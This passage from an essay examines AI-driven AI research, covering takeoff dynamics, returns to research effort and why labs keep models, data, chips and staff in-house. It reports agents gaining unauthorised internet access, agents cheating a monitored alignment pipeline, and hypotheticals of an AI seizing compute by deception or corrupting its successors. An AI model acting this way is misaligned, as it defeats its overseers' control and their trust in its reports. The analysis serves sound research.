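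Copies also tend to share weaknesses. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave 55 real software problems to 30 agents, which were repeated runs of two Claude models under three sets of instructions. Every round had at least one problem that none of the agents solved, and most of the agents failed on 23 of the 55. Choosing the best answer from a group reaches the best agent's limit sooner but does not raise it. A majority vote can do better, but only if the agents fail on different problems. The researchers say this is close to the weakest possible test of diversity because it used only one company's models. The study supports only the narrower point that a million copies of one model are not equivalent to a million different researchers.

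### Who commands the inputs?

The AI in Yudkowsky's explosive scenario obtains its own hardware, but in the scaffold experiments, people chose the models and starting agents, set up the tests and paid for the computing power. One run of the *Darwin Gödel Machine* took about two weeks in an isolated environment with strict time limits.

Hart and Moore define ownership as the right to exclude others from an asset. A lab has that right over its data centres and can shut a model out of them, but the model has no such right against the lab. Even if the model chose every experiment, it would do so only because the lab had delegated the choice and had not taken it back. A model could also acquire resources without permission. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI's agents obtained unauthorised internet access, but that is far less than holding enough computing power, for long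 enough, to train a frontier model.

### Is a successor the same AI?

The largest improvements so far have come from new models. When a training run ends, the old and new weights both exist and can run side by side, so under the definition used here they are two models. This definition is strict, since even the smallest update creates a new model, and lawmakers also have trouble deciding when an updated model counts as a new one. If we instead treat all the Claude models as one entity that has grown over several years, that entity is the lab, because the models are connected mostly by Anthropic's name, staff, data and training methods.

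A better argument for continuity relies on aims. If a successor had the same aims as its predecessor, it would extend the predecessor's influence even if their weights had nothing in common. Shared aims matter more than whether the two are strictly identical, because people who fear a single AI growing in power largely fear that it will use that power for the aims it began with.

An AI with lasting aims of its own might therefore refuse to build a successor. Suppose it aims to maximise one factory's output, and it designs a much more capable AI that emerges from training with the aim of maximising another factory's output. The two would compete for the same resources and the successor would probably win, so the first AI would have done better not to build it. Human developers face the same problem of making something more capable than themselves while being confident about what it will do.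 Yudkowsky mentions a related precaution, in which developers require an AI to prove that a change to itself preserves important qualities of its design. He expects this to cause long delays and put a careful project at a disadvantage against less careful ones.

This reason for restraint can fail if the lab is going to train a replacement anyway, because an AI might then prefer to influence the replacement rather than stand aside. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors, and Ord warns that one AI could deliberately corrupt all later ones. If that succeeded, a series of separate models would act like one agent. Other models may have no aims beyond their current task. They would have no such reason for restraint and would build a successor when told to, but the plan for growth would then be the lab's.

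An AI that wanted to preserve its aims would prefer to leave its weights alone and add copies, running time and better tools. Even a new scaffold carries some risk, because prompts and memory influence what a system pursues. But because these safer changes leave the model frozen, their gains are more likely to be limited. Building a new model offers more room for growth but a greater chance that the aims will change. The premise that the AI greatly improves therefore makes the premise that it remains the same less likely to hold.

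### When the model would be the right unit

Continual learning would ease that conflict. An AI with this ability would learn from its work as it went and retain what it learned, instead of waiting for a separate training run. Ord lists it among the skills that AI may still lack even when it performs very well on current tests. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* compares this to people, whose brains change as a result of the work they do. The AI would have to get better at learning as well as at its tasks, which the models in *Self-WSP* did not manage. It would also have to keep its aims as it changed, since gradual learning could alter them just as a new training run could.

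Copying makes it harder to attribute takeoff to a single model. If a million copies each learned from different work, they would soon be a million different models unless they regularly combined what they had learned. In Yudkowsky's most local version of takeoff, the AI can spread across more and more hardware and still pursue one coherent set of goals. In his most global version, large AIs cannot communicate internally fast enough, so they split into parts with their own goals.

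The other condition is independent control of computing power. An AI might earn money and rent chips, or it might take them by force or deception. Its control would have to last, because a supplier that could cut it off would still control its access to chips. An AI that learned continually on a lab's chips would still be the lab's asset, however fast it improved. If an AI controlled its own chips but could not improve its weights, it could run more copies of itself, but it would remain near the limits of its model until it trained a successor. Only an AI with both abilities, and with aims that stayed stable as it learned, would contain the feedback loop and decide how to use the inputs.

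## Is the automated research process an entity in its own right?

A lab can have a feedback loop without keeping any one model. It can use each model to help develop the next and then retire it, while the research pipeline continues. If new models supply most of the labour for later rounds of research, the loop belongs to the pipeline rather than to any particular model.

### From an idea to the next model

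The pipeline starts with a decision about what to try. Anthropic tested how well its models make such decisions, using 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which knew how the session had ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It preferred the best model's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher chose badly, these figures show that the models are improving, but not that they have better judgement than the researchers. People still choose which problems to work on.

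Automation is much further along in writing code, with AI writing over 80% of it at Anthropic. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

Agents then run experiments with the code, and can also repair the systems those experiments depend on. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little guidance. In about two hours, Claude found the debugging setting that was causing the crashes, a job that would normally have taken two or three days.

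Somebody also has to judge whether a change helped. This is easy when the goal is to make a program run faster, but hard for much research on AI safety. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice.

Changes that pass go into a training run, which can take three months or more for a frontier model. The lab can use the finished model for research almost immediately. But a pipeline contains several loops of different lengths. Ord lists changes to the scaffold, fine-tuning of the weights and improvements to the main training process, among others. A better scaffold can help with the next experiment, while a better way to train a model from scratch helps only after the next long run.

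According to Yang (2026), in the Chinese-language article *Claude Already "Leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D Work*, AI was doing 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision by August 2026. Its part in the whole process was wider, since it at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work that month, when about 30,000 agents were running at the same time, but it was not fully autonomous in any of the work measured.

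These percentages depend on how Anthropic counts work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) explains that the company divided its model research into 378 kinds of task and weighted each by the staff time spent on it. This could understate automation, since staff may spend little time on a task once AI has taken it over.

The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected AI's role in research to grow in three stages. AI would first speed up individual researchers, then handle parts of a project under human direction, and finally run complete research cycles. Anthropic's figures correspond to the second stage. One professor predicted that in the third stage "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies would try to remove people from the process.

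### AI agents as alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) shows most of these steps in one small pipeline. AI agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small, openly available models. The misbehaviours included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

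For each kind of misbehaviour, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five other agents, working in parallel, each chose a method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results. After a monitoring agent checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test data or copying answers from a stronger model, each of the five trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate evaluator scored it. All five could read the results on a shared forum and leaderboard. They repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours, each starting every round in a fresh session with a memory file of what it had already tried.

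The best methods reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour, including on tests the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while methods from six human researchers closed 20% on average. But Anthropic reports that Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one. The researchers also had one attempt each and could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as evidence that agents can produce many promising methods for people to refine.

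Some of the agents' success came from how the researchers had organised them. In runs on sycophancy, removing the shared forum cut the proportion of the gap closed from 23.3% to 17.1%, and removing the literature survey cut it from 29.4% to 20.7%. The underlying model was the same throughout, so these losses suggest that a pipeline can have abilities that its model lacks on its own. The evidence is thin because each comparison rests on single runs. In a larger test, 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea performed similarly to 30 in which the agents chose their own.

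People still chose the ten problems, built the tests, defined the score and set the budget. Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance.

This pipeline lacked the final step, because the small models that the agents improved did no research themselves. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap with around 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%. Sonnet 5 had therefore done useful work on a stronger model, but it improved that model's behaviour and not its research ability, so the work would not by itself make the next round of research faster.

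### Returns to research effort

Whether a complete loop accelerates depends on how much the software improves for a given amount of research. Economists measure this with the returns to research effort, *r*, the number of times AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. If *r* is 1.3, doubling cumulative research multiplies the AI workforce by about 2.5. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but with 2.5 times as many workers it takes only 81% as long. If *r* is 0.8, the workforce grows by a factor of only 1.7, and the next doubling takes 15% longer.

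Chan and colleagues model the growth of software quality, *A*, as *dA/dt = A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ, where *E* is research labour, λ is how strongly extra labour speeds up progress, and β is how quickly ideas become harder to find. Under full automation, *E* is proportional to *A*, so the growth rate rises with *A* only if λ is larger than β. This is the same as saying that *r*, which is λ/β, must be above 1.

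They take their values from the researchers Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. The uncertainty is large, and in two of the three areas the 90% interval includes values below 1.

With the average of these estimates, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months if nothing else slowed it. The forecast uses a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. If both were half as large, *r* would be the same but the tenfold speedup would take about 32 months. A λ above 1 is surprising, because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Ord and Tadepalli both cap λ at 1, since researchers duplicate some of each other's work.

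Ord also points out that models of this kind describe a "labour explosion", in which the same chips run more and more AI researchers of a given ability. He considers this a lower bound, since AI could also use its research to become more intelligent.

### What could slow the loop

Chan and colleagues discuss four frictions. The first is diminishing returns, which *r* is meant to capture. The others are shortages of computing power and data, tasks that AI cannot do, and steps that simply take time.

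Computing power is the most disputed. Automated researchers need chips both to run on and to test their ideas. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how easily research labour can replace computing power, and Tadepalli reports that they got opposite answers from two ways of counting. When they counted all the computing power used in research, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, meaning that extra labour can readily make up for missing chips. When they counted only experiments at the scale of frontier models, it was about zero, meaning that extra labour doesn't help without extra chips.

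The dispute is therefore largely about whether small experiments show what will work in large models. If they do not, more efficient software will not remove the bottleneck, because it increases what a lab can train as much as what it can test. An experiment near frontier scale would still use the same share of the lab's chips. Researchers can already make some predictions from very small models, but Chan and colleagues say there is too little data to settle the question.

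In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research employees, the median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall rate of progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, and its guess is that people working about five times as fast would be enough. Anthropic's estimate is more plausible if the main limit on research is chips rather than people's time.

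Data is a smaller obstacle in AI research than in many other fields. The supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028, but agents can generate their own data by changing a program and measuring the result. In biology, they might have to wait for laboratory work.

The evidence about tasks that resist automation is only indirect. In one economic model, fast enough automation could overcome them, but the model includes hardware as well as software improvements. Ord proves that if each turn of the loop has some minimum length, capability cannot become infinite in finite time, however large the improvements are. But capability could still grow faster than exponentially. Long training runs therefore do not rule out an explosion in the sense of years of progress in months.

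Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

### Two conditions instead of one

With a single *r*, researchers are interchangeable, so enough beginners can replace any expert. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work each chip does on those tasks.

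In the model, the number of human researchers and the stock of chips are fixed. Research involves many different tasks, and doing more of one cannot fully make up for neglecting another.

If only efficiency improves, work on the automated tasks becomes plentiful, but people still have to do the rest, and their speed limits how fast research can go. That limit rises only when AI takes over more tasks and people can concentrate on those that remain. With Tadepalli's baseline figures, halving the share of tasks that only humans can do raises the limit about sixfold.

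Suppose instead that only capability improves. AI can now do more kinds of task, but the same chips have to cover all of them, so the AI workforce is no larger. Total research cannot exceed what the human and AI workforces supply together.

Research is limited by the work done per chip and by the human ceiling, which is the limit set by the tasks humans still do. In the long run, the slower-growing limit determines the pace of research. The efficiency return is the number of times the work done per chip doubles when cumulative research doubles, and the capability return is the number of times the human ceiling doubles over the same period. A software intelligence explosion occurs only if both returns exceed 1, because both limits have to grow fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. An explosion does not require full automation, because the human share of tasks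 can keep shrinking without reaching zero.

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at leading labs about 2.4-fold. In logarithms, these growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives an efficiency return of 1.07.

Tadepalli measures capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. He also estimates how research time divides between short and long tasks, and concludes that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. The resulting capability return is 3.45. The 60% estimate is weak because he derived it from only 15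 tasks longer than four hours.

In the long run, the smaller return, 1.07, determines how the growth rate changes. A 1% increase in cumulative research would raise the growth rate by 0.07%, for example from 100% a year to 100.07%. If the smaller return were 0.9, the same increase would lower the growth rate by 0.1%, and progress would slow even as AI did more of the research.

A return of 1.07 meets the formal condition for an explosion, but the acceleration is weak. Ten doublings of cumulative research, about a thousandfold increase, would raise the growth rate by only 60% or so. Raising it tenfold would take about 47 doublings.

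The estimates are also uncertain. Tadepalli ran the model with 200,000 random combinations of plausible values. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. He stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. His finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more robust, because efficiency had the smaller return in 80% of the combinations. But the model includes only the chips that run AI researchers, not those needed for experiments, so it cannot help settle the dispute over computing power.

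### Whose researchers, and whose chips?

No company is named in these equations. Tadepalli assumes that someone divides staff and chips among tasks to produce the most research, and he says this is consistent with a profit-maximising developer doing so internally. The pipeline in his model therefore belongs to one lab.

His data cover more than a single lab. His estimate of growth in research staff is based on OpenAI and other leading labs. His estimate of growth in efficiency is based partly on the prices of openly available models and partly on a decade of progress across the field, so it includes ideas from universities and rival companies but leaves out improvements that a lab has kept secret.

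The mismatch could matter a great deal. Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff across the sector grow by only about 23% a year. Dividing the growth in efficiency by that figure would raise the efficiency return from 1.07 to about 4.4. But if half of a lab's efficiency gains came from outsiders' ideas, the return on its own research would be only about 0.53, and its progress would slow if it were cut off from those ideas.

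Chan and colleagues' argument has a similar gap. Ho and Whitfill's *r* describes a whole field, because they measure research labour by counting everyone who has published a paper in an area, whereas the estimate that AI could supply millions of researchers is for one company. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) per day, and a day of research takes an AI about 500,000 tokens, which gives 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty of about tenfold either way. Combining the two estimates assumes that a lab working alone would get the same returns as a field whose members read each other's papers. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide their research spending, which would allow better estimates.

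### An entity that owns nothing

The automated research process takes in AI labour and produces better AI labour. This makes it the strongest candidate so far for the system that contains the whole feedback loop, at least if research labour is the main input.

But a pipeline has no chips or money of its own and cannot sign a contract. Grossman and Hart defined a firm as the assets it owns, and by that definition a pipeline is only something a firm does with its assets. Its goals come from the firm too. Chen and colleagues' agents worked on deception because people had given them that problem and a way to score it. If a lab moved all its agents from AI research to customers' work, the agents would be just as capable, but the loop of AI improving AI would stop.

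This objection is decisive on the question of control but weaker on growth. In Tadepalli's model, halving the pipeline's chips slows progress without changing either return, so a loop that was going to accelerate would still do so from a lower starting speed. The owner's budget therefore sets the pace, but to stop the acceleration the owner would have to keep removing chips as the software improved, or stop using new models for research. The pipeline has its own dynamics in the sense that its owner can interrupt them but cannot choose the returns.

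It is therefore reasonable to treat the pipeline as the thing that accelerates, but not as an actor that seeks to accelerate. If its agents chose their own goals and controlled a budget large enough to buy chips, it would come closer to being an actor and would have most of the features of a firm.

The pipeline also need not lie inside a single lab, because a loop can span several firms. Its boundary matches the lab's only if the lab has good reasons to do all the steps itself.

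## Why would a lab keep the research loop in-house?

If a lab bought every step of its research from outsiders, a supplier could use the lab's dependence to demand better terms (hold-up), or could leak what it learned about the lab's work to a rival. Hold-up is mostly a risk for inputs that are worth little outside the lab's relationship with that supplier. Leaks do the most harm when a rival could use what was leaked just as well as the lab could.

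| Input | Value to other companies | Main danger | Usual arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest models | High for anyone with enough chips | Theft, or rivals learning from the model's answers | Labs own the weights and sell access |
| Algorithmic ideas | High | Leaks | Labs keep them secret |
| Computing power | High for standard chips, lower for a site designed around one lab | Losing it, or paying more, at a bad moment | Labs rent most of it |
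| Training data and environments | High for general material, low for tasks taken from a lab's own research | Revealing the lab's plans | Labs buy much of it and make some |
| Coding tools | High | Losing access to models, or exposing code | Labs build their own or buy the maker |
| Skilled staff | High | Departures | Labs employ them but cannot own them |

Most of these inputs would be useful to many companies, so asset specificity explains in-house research at AI labs less well than it explains who owns printing presses. If labs keep much of the loop in-house, the more likely reason is Arrow's problem, which is that knowledge is hard to sell without giving it away.

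### The strongest models and the ideas behind them

A model's weights are easy to move. *Transformative AI and Firms* (Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, 2025) compares them with human expertise. A senior lawyer may be unable to explain how she judges a complex case, so another firm would have to hire her to get her judgement. A model's knowledge is just as hard to put into words, but copying the weights transfers it to another machine.

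Labs therefore sell access and keep the weights. A customer sends a request, the model runs on computers that the lab or its cloud provider controls, and the customer receives only the answer. This partly solves Arrow's problem, because customers can try the model without acquiring it. It also lets labs sell to many customers. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

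Selling a model's answers still gives something away, because a rival can collect large numbers of them and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. The seller can forbid this by contract, but then has to spot it among ordinary requests. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI wrote that Elon Musk had admitted under oath that his lab, xAI, violated OpenAI's terms of service, and linked to a report that xAI had distilled OpenAI's data.

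A lab can protect its research advantage most surely by limiting a model to internal deployment, meaning that only the lab itself uses it. This costs the lab revenue, but the benefit grows with the model's skill at AI research. A model that is only good at answering customers' questions does little for a rival's research. But if a model could do most of the work of developing its successor, selling a rival access would mean selling it a research workforce. The lab might then do better to sell an older model and keep the newest for itself. Labs also hold models back for safety reasons, such as a model's skill at hacking, so an unreleased model is not in itself evidence that a lab is protecting a research advantage.

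Algorithmic ideas are harder to sell than models because Arrow's problem applies to them in full. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that trade-secret law, confidentiality agreements and employees' legal duties let companies keep such inventions to themselves. A lab then profits from an idea by selling a better or cheaper model. Chatterji and colleagues raise the possibility that AI will become good enough to uncover competitors' secrets. Companies have often limited their contracts with each other for fear of losing intellectual property, so they would have less to lose by outsourcing if they could no longer keep it secret.

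### Windsurf and Cursor

Companies that make coding tools depend on models from labs that compete with each other, and sometimes with the toolmaker. This dependence has affected two toolmakers that a lab had bought or was about to buy.

In June 2025, shortly after news broke that OpenAI planned to buy the coding company Windsurf for about $3 billion, Anthropic cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude 3.x models. Windsurf had less than a week's notice and was willing to keep paying, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which Windsurf wrote before Cognition bought it. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing power.

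Anthropic refused to sell to a company that a rival was about to own. It did not ask for a higher price, so this was not hold-up in the usual sense. By 16 July, after OpenAI's bid failed, Windsurf's paying users had direct access to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4. The timing fits Kaplan's main explanation, but Anthropic was also adding capacity, so it doesn't rule out the shortage. Windsurf also had alternatives. It discounted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter, and its users could still reach Claude through their own Anthropic accounts.

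SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February 2026, completed its $60 billion purchase of the second company, Cursor, on 14 August. In its announcement, Cursor (2026) said that access to SpaceX's huge stock of chips would help it build stronger and cheaper models. SpaceX gained a product that programmers use all day and that could help it improve its models. Hadfield and Koh describe "automation feedback loops", in which AI agents generate training data as they work and the data improve later agents.

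Constantin reported in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) that Cursor and SpaceX had already built a model together, Grok 4.5, in July. Joint development therefore doesn't strictly require a single owner. But this is weak evidence that a contract alone would have been enough, because Cursor describes its partnership with SpaceX, announced in April, as the start of the acquisition. Both sides therefore had less reason to guard against each other than two companies that expected to stay separate.

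After the purchase, OpenAI gave notice on 28 August that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide new ones in the meantime. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. OpenAI's contract allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of control. Such a clause is a sensible response to the problem Grossman and Hart describe, because OpenAI could not list in advance everything a new owner might do.

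The cutoff never happened, because OpenAI extended the deadline and on 2 December announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had renamed Cursor as Grok Build. According to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026), the agreement strengthened protections around the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, and OpenAI said technical progress by both teams had made it possible. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) lists models from Anthropic and Google in the tool as well.

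Rival labs can do business with each other if the seller can limit what the buyer does with the outputs. Such deals are easier for a product used by outside programmers than for a lab's own research, because the research requests would reveal to the seller what the lab was trying to discover.

### What a model's maker can still decide

Customers who buy access have the opposite worry, that the lab may change the model, restrict its use or withdraw it. The lab can do this wherever the contract doesn't prevent it, because owning the weights gives it the residual control rights over them.

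A dispute of this kind led the US government to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon ended its contracts with Anthropic, according to *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* (Particle News), and the company went to court.

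A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. But in August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The government may therefore have had motives other than its concern about control. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, though Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

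Whatever the motive, the concern applies to any model whose maker keeps the weights. A contract that permitted every lawful use would remove the dispute about weapons and surveillance, but the maker could still train the next version to behave differently, and the buyer might not notice. Grossman and Hart's theory suggests that a buyer with enough at stake should want to own a copy of the weights and the right to modify it, rather than buy access.

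A lab that ran its research on a rival's model would be in the Pentagon's position and would also reveal its research to a competitor. This is a strong reason for a frontier lab to use its own models for research, even when another company's are slightly better. A lab that is far behind might accept the risk, because it has fewer secrets to lose and more to gain from a stronger model.

### Data and training environments

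Meta's investment in Scale AI, which organised people to label training data for several labs, tested how much labs mind sharing a supplier with a rival. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as Metz reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025).

Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave after Scale's deal with Meta, according to a Reuters report in Ada Derana's *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025). It had planned to pay Scale about $200 million that year for labelled data. AI developers feared that the data they shared with Scale would expose their strategies to Meta, Verdict reported. If a lab suddenly asks for thousands of difficult chemistry problems, even the order gives the supplier a good idea of what the lab's next model is supposed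 to do.

Meta's shares in Scale carried no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). In Grossman and Hart's terms, Meta bought a share of the profits without the residual control rights. Customers planned to leave anyway, which suggests that they worried more about what Meta might learn than about what it could order Scale to do.

OpenAI's departure is weaker evidence. Its chief financial officer said just after the deal that OpenAI intended to keep working with Scale. A spokesperson later said OpenAI had been winding the relationship down for months because it needed more specialised data, and that Scale supplied only a small part of its needs.

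The customers could switch suppliers instead of bringing the work in-house. OpenAI was relying more on other suppliers, including Mercor, which finds experts to help develop models. The newsletter ARPU reported that Handshake saw demand from top labs triple overnight, and that the head of Labelbox expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue. Handshake and Labelbox were describing their own success, but their accounts suggest that labs had alternatives. ARPU also reported that many labs wanted to build their own labelling teams. If customers value a supplier's independence, buying the supplier destroys some of its worth.

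A lab can therefore buy general data from a neutral outside supplier. Material about AI research is harder to outsource. No supplier could have written Anthropic's test of research judgement, for example, without seeing records of unpublished work by Anthropic's researchers. A training environment built from such records would be most useful to the lab that made them, so outsourcing it would risk hold-up. If the environment leaked, it would also show a rival which approaches the lab had tried and abandoned.

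### Computing power

Standard chips are useful to any lab, so under the theory a lab has little reason to own them as long as it can count on keeping access to them. But renting at short notice can be expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term commitments, more than a quarter of its operating expenses. It said in its securities filing that this cost significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. It attributed that quarter's operating loss of $567 million, on revenue of $17 billion, to the short-term computing power and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations.

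A high price is not in itself hold-up, because everyone pays more when chips are scarce. But a lab that needs chips in the middle of a training run can't easily refuse an increase, whatever the supplier's reason.

Anthropic has responded by making long-term commitments that it put at about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure over the next two decades. This includes about $121.3 billion for Google's cloud. At the third quarter's rate, the total equals about 13 years of the company's revenue. It excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Long contracts make it harder for suppliers to cut the lab off or overcharge it, but the lab has to pay for the chips even if demand for its models falls.

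Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that much of the committed money is for Anthropic Direct, the company's dedicated infrastructure, which is meant to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity. A data centre designed around one lab is more specific than rented standard chips, so the theory predicts closer ties between that lab and whoever builds it. The lower price is also enough to explain the switch to dedicated infrastructure.

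Labs and their suppliers can also combine contracts with shareholdings. According to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, Anthropic promised in April 2026 to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, and Amazon committed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic. Amazon has less to gain by overcharging a company it partly owns, because some of the loss would fall on its own investment. GM and Fisher Body had a similar arrangement, except that the customer held shares in the supplier.

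Anthropic's deal with SpaceX looks riskier. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for access to SpaceX's Colossus data centres, but either company can leave with 90 days' notice. A frontier training run can last longer than that, so SpaceX, which owns a rival lab, could end Anthropic's access before a run finishes. SpaceX would lose $15 billion a year by ending the deal, which gives Anthropic some protection, but less if SpaceX could quickly find another customer for the chips. SpaceX also sells Anthropic's models through Grok Build, so Anthropic could retaliate by withdrawing them.

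A lab that rents chips decides what runs on them until the contract ends. This gives it day-to-day control over its research, but not the lasting control that comes with owning the chips.

### Selling computing time or using it

Labs pay for chips partly by running their models for customers, but an hour of computing time spent this way can't be used for research. Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* analyses a single AI that has to make this choice. Hoffman argues that an AI that can improve itself would leave everyone else behind, as some people expect, only if working on itself were its fastest way to progress. If it could progress faster by trading, its growth would depend on the growth of the wider economy.

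In Hoffman's model, an AI's intelligence rises with *X* = *S*^α × *H*^β, where *S* is software, which the AI has to write itself, *H* is hardware, which it has to buy, and the exponents measure how much each contributes. The AI devotes a share *A* of its effort to software and the rest to earning money for hardware. Its intelligence grows fastest when *A* = α/(α+β), so if software and hardware contribute equally, the AI should devote half its effort to each.

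A lab faces a similar choice between using its computing time for research and selling it to customers. Suppose its software and hardware both stand at 100 and it has 100 units of computing time. Each unit used for research adds 1 to software, while each unit sold earns enough to add 1 to hardware. If the lab uses all its time for research, software times hardware is 200 × 100 = 20,000. Selling all of it gives the same total, 100 × 200, while an even split gives 150 × 150 = 22,500.

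In the long run, the best share does not depend on the price of chips. When chips are expensive, each sale buys fewer of them, but the lab also owns fewer, so each extra chip contributes more. But if the price doubled overnight, the lab would do best to use all 100 units for research, which gives 200 × 100 = 20,000, compared with 150 × 125 = 18,750 for an even split. It would return to selling once its software had caught up.

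Investors' money matters more than the price of chips. If investors paid for 100 units of hardware, the lab could use all its computing time for research and reach 200 × 200 = 40,000. Anthropic raised $65 billion in one funding round in 2026, according to Particle News. That much money lets a lab sell less of its computing time, but it also makes its growth depend on investors' confidence.

Hoffman assumes that each project's software improvements stay private. If projects shared or licensed them, anyone could assemble a leading AI whenever it was profitable, and a single winner would be unlikely. Leaks also give a lab less reason to do its own research. If the lab in the example could copy 50 points of software from its rivals without using any of its own units, it would do best to use only 25 units for research and sell the other 75, for a result of 175 × 175 = 30,625.

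The model is too simple to show how labs should divide their chips in practice, because it omits the many experiments that produce nothing and the possibility that customers will leave. But it explains why a lab determined to speed up its research might still sell access widely, since the sales pay for the next round of chips.

### Staff

A good AI researcher is valuable to every lab. Some of her knowledge is specific to her employer, such as how its code works and which experiments have failed there, but even this could save a rival a lot of time. Trade-secret law forbids her to pass on confidential methods, but it is hard to enforce against someone who knows which approaches are not worth trying. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

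Several large AI companies have paid mainly for another company's people without buying the rest of the business. After OpenAI's bid for Windsurf failed, Google hired the company's leaders and paid a large fee to license its technology, and Cognition took over what remained. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* compares Google's deal to its earlier one with Character.AI, Microsoft's with Inflection and Amazon's with Adept. It explains that such arrangements avoid the risk that regulators will delay or block a purchase. They would make little sense if most of a company's value lay in assets that stayed behind when its leaders left.

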